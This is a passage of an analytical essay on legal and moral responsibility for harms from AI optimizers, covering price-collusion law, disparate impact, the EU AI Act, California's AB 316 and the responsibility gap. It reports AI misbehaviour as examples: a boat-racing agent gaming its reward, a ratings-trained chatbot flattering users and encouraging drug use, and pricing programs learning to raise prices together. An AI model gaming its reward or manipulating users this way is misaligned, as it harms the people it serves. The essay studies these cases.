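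That helps to explain why corrections for ordinary flaws seem to reduce performance so little. Fein and colleagues' reward models ranked answers correctly 70.1% of the time on a standard benchmark before the corrections and 69.3% with all of them applied. When the researchers used the length correction to choose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. With ArtifactReward, the aesthetic score of Hong and colleagues' image model fell from 0.61 to 0.55, largely because its colours became less exaggerated, which few people would regard as a sacrifice.

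Meta's system, which is meant to distribute advertisements fairly, has clearer drawbacks. Across Imana and colleagues' 36 pairs, turning it on reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised advertisers' cost of reaching each thousand by 12%.

Much of that cost was avoidable. The researchers also split a $20 budget equally among four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Landlords couldn't copy the method, because the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target people by protected characteristics, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes. It would then use race and gender openly to prevent discrimination, the opposite of the approach behind Special Ad Audiences.

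### Who decides what to exclude

In the experiments by Fein and colleagues and by Shinoda and colleagues, researchers chose which biases to try to remove, and their choices affected nobody outside the experiments. With deployed systems, the company that runs the system usually chooses what to exclude. When OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025, it blocked imitations of individual living artists but allowed the styles of whole studios. Users promptly made huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, although its co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, was alive and had not been asked.

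The Variance Reduction System is unusual because the Justice Department had to approve it and negotiated its targets with Meta under a court's supervision. The system is still narrower than the complaint, which listed seven characteristics, including disability, religion and national origin. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a critique for the advocacy group Upturn, notes that the system covers only race and gender, and doesn't address discrimination against groups defined by both, such as Black women.

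Ebadolahi argues that platforms should ask users what they want to see instead of relying on predicted relevance. Imana and colleagues suggest letting people turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit advertisements. A woman looking for lumber work could then stop Facebook's estimate of her interests from counting against her, though she might still miss a lumber job advertisement if other companies bid more to reach women.

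## Legal and philosophical arguments about who is responsible

Suppose a shopper buys a desk because the furniture shop's program wrote "Only 2 left!" about a stock of four hundred. To win a claim for deceit in California, she would have to show that someone wilfully deceived her and meant her to act on the lie, but nobody at the shop did either. The FTC, however, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable shoppers about something that matters to their purchase, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them.

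Many legal disputes about contested shortcuts depend on whether liability is based on intention or effect. A company may avoid liability based on intention when its optimizer does something nobody asked for, but its good intentions don't help if liability is based on effect. Competition law usually considers instead whether sellers agreed with each other.

### Pricing and the need for an agreement

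Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree on their prices, a court can find a violation without examining the agreement's effect on the market or the sellers' intentions. Without an agreement, even very high prices don't violate Section 1. Sellers may legally watch and match one another's prices, which lawyers call tacit collusion.

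The simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study raised prices without an agreement in the ordinary sense, since each ran its own program and no person discussed prices with anyone. Harrington (2018) argued in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that such collusion doesn't violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. He proposed making it unlawful by banning certain pricing rules, which investigators could look for by testing the program. Tests of Q-learning sellers have produced conflicting results, which shows how hard such testing might be.

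Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, disagrees with Harrington and argues that antitrust law can already reach algorithms, because the assumptions behind the tolerance of tacit collusion don't apply to them. One traditional reason for tolerance is that a court can't sensibly order a shopkeeper to ignore a competitor's prices. A court could order a company to retrain a program, which gives Sethi's argument some force. But American courts still require an agreement, which tacit collusion lacks even when a remedy is practical.

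European law has a similar gap. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, finds that the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements deals poorly with programs that learn to coordinate without any human agreement. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023), EU guidelines treat a company's independent use of a pricing tool with public data as lawful in principle, but competitors that feed confidential data into the same tool may be exchanging information unlawfully.

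The leading American cases also concern shared tools. Two groups of hotel guests sued over pricing software from Cendyn, which reportedly boasted that hotels accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The guests had dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and they didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The court found it insufficient to allege only that several hotels had licensed the same software and prices had risen.

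In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit allowed a similar case by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels to proceed. The guests alleged that the software analysed each hotel's private data along with its rivals', and that Cendyn told hotels to override its prices only in "need and extreme circumstances". They also said that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them, although a casino normally wants its rooms full of gamblers. Nobody has proved these allegations, and the court decided only that, if true, they made an agreement plausible.

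*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the Third Circuit's decision could lead to Supreme Court review. The Supreme Court had declined to hear the Las Vegas case three months earlier. The conflict between the two decisions may be smaller than it looks, because the Ninth Circuit never ruled on whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed among themselves. Neither decision would apply to sellers that use separate programs and never communicate.

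California has gone a little further with *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025). It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, which probably changes little. It also forbids coercing someone to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends, even without an agreement between competitors. The law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether, for example, it covers scoring hotels on how often they override the software.

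The law also makes it easier to bring any case under California's main antitrust statute. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it needn't include facts that tend to rule out independent action. These changes took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes in *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. According to a legislative analysis quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, companies using their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected". AB 325 therefore does not cover the situation in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, where each seller's own program learns to charge more.

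### Discrimination without intent

US discrimination law covers both disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and the company couldn't show that they measured ability to do the work.

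Suppose an employer's screening program passes 60% of men and 40% of women. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths that federal agencies have traditionally used as a warning level. The employer can defend the program by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. An applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with a smaller gap.

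That last step suits optimizers, because a search for the highest score usually rejects many alternatives that scored almost as well. If one of them would have passed 58% of men and 52% of women with the same accuracy, the employer would struggle to justify its choice. The rule is less certain to apply to an advertising platform, because the federal employment statute covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and a company that decides who sees a job advertisement may be none of these.

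The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then closed its pending cases that relied on disparate impact alone, and in December the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers. But they seldom have the data to show that a hiring program disadvantages a group, which federal investigators could have obtained.

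Several states have kept or extended their own rules. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply disparate impact to automated hiring tools and treat an employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, as relevant evidence. An employer that didn't test is therefore in a worse position there than one that tested and fixed the problems it found. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating.

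### Manipulation in the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

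The word "purposefully" seems to reintroduce a requirement of intent. The Act's preamble weakens that requirement by stating that neither the provider nor the deployer needs to intend significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines go further, accepting that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. Under that reading, the ban could cover a therapy chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged a man to take methamphetamine, even though its developer only wanted good ratings.

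The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what advertising optimizers do. A shopper who hurries to buy a desk she would have bought next week has hardly suffered significant harm. She would have to rely on European consumer law, which forbids misleading sales practices without requiring proof that the seller meant to mislead.

### Blaming the machine

A company might accept that its system caused harm but argue that the system acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, after its chatbot gave a customer false information about a discount. A Canadian tribunal interpreted the argument as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it.

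Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was before the legislature, described the defence as theoretical and unlikely to succeed in any case. The industry group TechNet objected that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability and so create strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. The committee replied that the bill left the grounds of liability unchanged.

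The final text supports the committee. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and how far other people were at fault. The furniture shop and the engineers who wrote its advertising program could therefore blame each other, but not the program. Either could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the program did. If that is true, the law rules out blaming the program but does not identify anyone responsible for the harm.

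The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* relies less on foresight because it makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* explains. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect on the product of any ability to keep learning after release.

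A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that arose after it sold the product. It can still be liable if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, an exception that covers most chatbots that a company runs on its own servers. Courts must also presume a defect if the company disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence, though the company can rebut the presumption.

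A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence fails if the defect was discoverable and the company's own engineers simply hadn't looked for it. Member states can remove the defence for some products.

But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Injury includes medically recognized harm to psychological health, so someone who became ill after a chatbot reinforced their delusions might have a claim. A driver who paid too much for petrol, a woman who never saw a job advertisement or a painter who lost commissions would have no claim under the directive.

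### Judging AI by objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a more general way to apply laws that require intention. They argue that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so courts shouldn't look for any. They recommend two methods the law already uses for people and companies. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

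Under the first method, a court would treat "Only 2 left!" as a deliberate lie, because it obviously leads customers to a false belief about the stock. The shop would be in much the same position as if an employee had written the phrase knowing it was false. Ayres and Balkin support this result because they think replacing a person with a machine should not reduce the care anyone owes customers.

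They argue for objective standards because the reasons for shielding people from such standards don't apply to AI programs. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That rule protects honest speakers, who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of making a mistake. An AI program has no liberty to protect and doesn't keep quiet out of fear.

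A developer that is liable for careless mistakes about politicians could make its chatbot refuse to discuss their misconduct, and readers would lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin answer this objection by arguing that the law doesn't protect malicious defamation by people just because an audience wants to hear it. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because readers also benefit when the law protects speakers who make honest mistakes. The objection is weaker for false scarcity or invented evidence, because people lose little when a company becomes more cautious about those.

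In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, but they don't want to make AI systems legal persons. Their proposal might distinguish a chatbot that adapts its lies to gullible users from a program that merely repeats a popular phrase, a difference that matters less to Ayres and Balkin.

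Ayres and Balkin's presumption covers only foreseeable consequences, and reasonable care usually means care against foreseeable risks. Neither would cover a tactic that no reasonable person could have expected. An older philosophical argument about blame also centers on whether learning systems produce many such tactics.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument can be put in three premises:

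1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine lack that control and foresight over its particular actions, because its behaviour depends on what it learns after they have built it.
3. Nobody else meets the conditions either, and the machine isn't the kind of thing that deserves blame.

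So nobody deserves blame for those actions. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

Responsibility plausibly requires control and foresight, but people needn't have either at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it hits someone, but we blame him because he could control his drinking earlier and knew what it might lead to. Philosophers call this tracing. We could similarly trace a chatbot's lie back to its developers' decision to train it on users' ratings.

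The philosopher Manuel Vargas pointed out in 2005 that tracing works only if the person making the earlier choice had some foresight of its results. He imagined a manager who lays off staff with casual cruelty because, as a teenager, he made himself into a jerk to impress girls. At 15 he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. A defender of Matthias can compare the first engineers to train chatbots on ratings to that teenager, but the comparison is imperfect because the engineers chose the training in order to change the chatbots' behaviour, and they had the time and expertise to consider how it might go wrong.

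### Choosing the score as a form of control

The claim that designers lack control is harder to defend. Designers choose the score, the training data, the strength of any KL penalty and when to stop, even though they don't choose each output. The California committee's analysis gives the example of a boat-racing program that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked on early in his career. Someone had chosen to reward points instead of finishing, and the program collected more points by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire than it could by completing the race.

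Developers can also control a system after training it. OpenAI's developers couldn't have specified in advance what their flattering chatbot would say to each user, but they could change the weight on thumbs-up clicks, and they restored the previous version in about a day. Someone who can stop a machine and decides to keep running it has a good deal of control over what it does next.

Defenders of the gap can reply that choosing a goal isn't the same as choosing the means. The people who ran the pricing simulations rewarded profit and got high prices, and economists still disagree about how the programs reached them. The researchers didn't fully understand the result, but they could still change it. When they removed the programs' memory of past prices, for example, most of the extra profit disappeared.

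A company's defence that it lacked control over an optimizer's tactic is stronger when no available setting would have removed the tactic without destroying the product. Even then, the company can decline to release the product. Doing so may be expensive, but that does not mean the company lacks control.

### How much a designer has to foresee

People can be responsible for harm they couldn't predict in detail, as long as they could foresee that kind of harm. A dog owner can't predict which visitor her dog will bite, but we still expect her to keep an aggressive dog on a lead. By the same reasoning, someone could be responsible for the words Promptist added to a request for a rabbit in a space suit, even though nobody could have predicted which words it would choose.

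Whether a designer should check for a shortcut depends more on the risk from that kind of shortcut than on the risk from any one instance. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an optimizer will come to rely on any particular artist's name, and that each such case would do $2,000 of harm. The expected harm is $2 per artist, which wouldn't justify a $100 check for one name. But if there are 500 well-known artists, the total expected harm is $1,000, and the same $100 check can search for all of them. American courts sometimes use a similar comparison to decide whether someone was negligent, weighing the cost of a precaution against the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

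*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a legal article about injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability merely because the harm happened through a new, complicated or obscure chain of events. For example, a developer may not have anticipated the exact argument a chatbot used to persuade a vulnerable user to stop taking his medicine, but bad medical advice is a familiar danger.

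Defenders of Matthias can object that this makes every harm foreseeable, because any designer knows that an optimizer may find something objectionable. If that knowledge is enough for blame, designers are to blame for every harm their optimizers cause, and the requirement of foresight no longer limits their responsibility.

The kind of shortcut a designer is expected to foresee therefore has to be narrow enough to suggest a precaution. A designer who knows that an optimizer may add artists' names can count them, and one who knows that it may tell users what they want to hear can test for flattery. Knowing only that something may go wrong doesn't suggest a particular precaution, though it is a reason to read some of the output before release and watch for complaints afterwards. A designer who did both and still missed a new kind of tactic would have a good excuse. Matthias's argument succeeds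 in that situation, but most contested shortcuts found so far are known tactics that someone could have listed beforehand.

### Repair without blame

Some responsibilities don't depend on blame. If a careful driver skids on invisible ice and breaks a fence, she may owe the owner an explanation and, in some legal systems, the cost of the repair, even though she did nothing wrong. The EU directive applies the same principle to defective products. A company whose optimizer has hurt people can likewise have a duty to stop the optimizer, tell the people affected and remedy the harm, even if no one could have predicted it.

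Matthias's defenders can accept all this and still say that the gap remains, because compensating victims doesn't settle who deserves blame. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people who suffer serious harm want to punish someone who deserves it, and that when a robot causes the harm, there may be no such person. They may then punish an innocent person or lose faith in the law.

That worry is most serious for machines that kill. For a misleading advertisement or a skewed audience, most victims would probably settle for having it stopped and corrected. A duty to repair also creates a new basis for blame. A company may not be at fault when its chatbot first flatters a user into a bad decision, but it will be if it reads the complaints and does nothing.

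### One hidden name and four parties

Suppose a restaurant owner asks an online service for a picture of a dragon over a harbour. The service's prompt optimizer, which is similar to Promptist, adds "by Greg Rutkowski" to the request before passing it to an image model. The owner sees only the picture and prints it on her menus. The others involved are the builder of the aesthetic score, the designer of the optimizer and the deployer, which is the company that runs the service.

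Rutkowski might have no legal claim against any of them. Copyright doesn't protect his style, and diners who never see his name can't easily mistake the style for an endorsement. The European directive doesn't cover lost commissions. In California, AB 316 would prevent the defendants from blaming the optimizer, but it wouldn't give Rutkowski a right to sue. The division of responsibility is still worth working out, because people can wrong someone without breaking a law, and a court that did recognize a claim would have to apportion fault.

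The optimizer's designer had the most control over whether an artist's name appeared in the prompt. He chose example prompts full of artists' names, trained the program to add what users had left out, and could have counted or deleted the names in an afternoon. If he noticed the names and reported them as a strength, as Mo and colleagues did with theirs, he can't call them unforeseeable. He has a better excuse if he published the program only for research and said clearly that it added names, because a deployer could then have removed them.

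The deployer is responsible for the secrecy. The optimizer was rewarded for attractive pictures, and hiding its prompts did not increase that reward, so somebody decided to show customers the picture without the rewritten request. The deployer could reverse that decision, filter out names, ask artists for permission or offer the names as an option. It earns money from each picture and can read its own logs. Under Ayres and Balkin's standard, it owes the same care as if it had hired a person to rewrite the prompts, and a firm would be expected to know if its employee secretly put a painter's name into every order.

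Whoever built the aesthetic score had much less to do with the result. The score rates the finished picture without the prompt, so it can't take into account whether a name was used. Its builder may have released it for sorting photographs, but should still explain whose ratings it learned from and what it leaves out, including whether an artist agreed to the use of his work. A company that sells a score for training optimizers should do more, such as testing what happens when someone maximizes it.

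The restaurant owner is the least responsible. She didn't ask for an imitation, and the service gave her no reason to suspect one. But if the service shows her the full prompt and she prints the picture anyway, she shares responsibility for the use of the name. Showing her the prompt doesn't by itself relieve the deployer of responsibility, though. Ayres and Balkin point out that in product liability a warning doesn't excuse a careless design. A line of small grey text that few customers read would also be a poor warning.

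One person's blame doesn't reduce another's. The designer is just as much to blame for failing to check the data, even though the deployer also failed to read its logs. A court may, however, divide damages by fault, and AB 316 allows defendants to argue for this. Under the European directive, where it applies, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which can then pursue the others.

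It can seem that no one is responsible even when someone is, because each party can point to another. The score's builder can say that someone else chose to optimize it, the product's designer can say that someone else sold the product, and the deployer can say that someone else trained it. Each statement is true, but none shows that the party making it took reasonable care.

### What earlier publications change

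The answers depend on when the service launched. In early September 2022, when Stable Diffusion was a few weeks old, a designer might have known that users added Rutkowski's name to prompts but not that he minded. Later that month, *MIT Technology Review* published his objections. Anyone who designed a prompt optimizer after that could have found them with a simple search.

Promptist appeared in December 2022, and its published examples included a prompt with Rutkowski's name that the user hadn't typed. After that, a designer using similar data should have expected its optimizer to add artists' names too. A deployer could have learned from the paper what to ask its supplier. The builder of an aesthetic score could see that an optimizer had been trained to raise one, and could no longer assume that people would use the score only for sorting.

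By 2025, cleaning the example data was no longer a sufficient precaution, because Kim and colleagues had shown that a general-purpose language model could propose artists' names without any set of example prompts. A designer who built on such a model after that should have checked its output as well as the data. Kim and colleagues' best printed prompts also contained no artists' names, which weakened the excuse that a good optimizer needs them.

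Publication does less to change what the restaurant owner should have known, because nobody expects her to read papers on prompt optimization before she orders a menu. A small deployer falls somewhere in between. It may have no researchers, but it chose to sell the tool, so it can reasonably be expected to search for known problems or pay someone who will.

After a complaint, a published warning can seem obvious even if it was one sentence among thousands of papers. A fair test is whether a competent person checking this kind of product for problems before release would probably have found the warning. Publications can also help a defendant. If several careful studies had looked for a tactic in similar systems and not found it, a designer who relied on them would have a stronger excuse than one who had read nothing.

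If responsibility depended on what a company actually knew, companies would benefit from not checking. A designer who counts the artists' names learns something that a careless designer can deny knowing. Judging both designers by what a reasonable check would have revealed removes that advantage.
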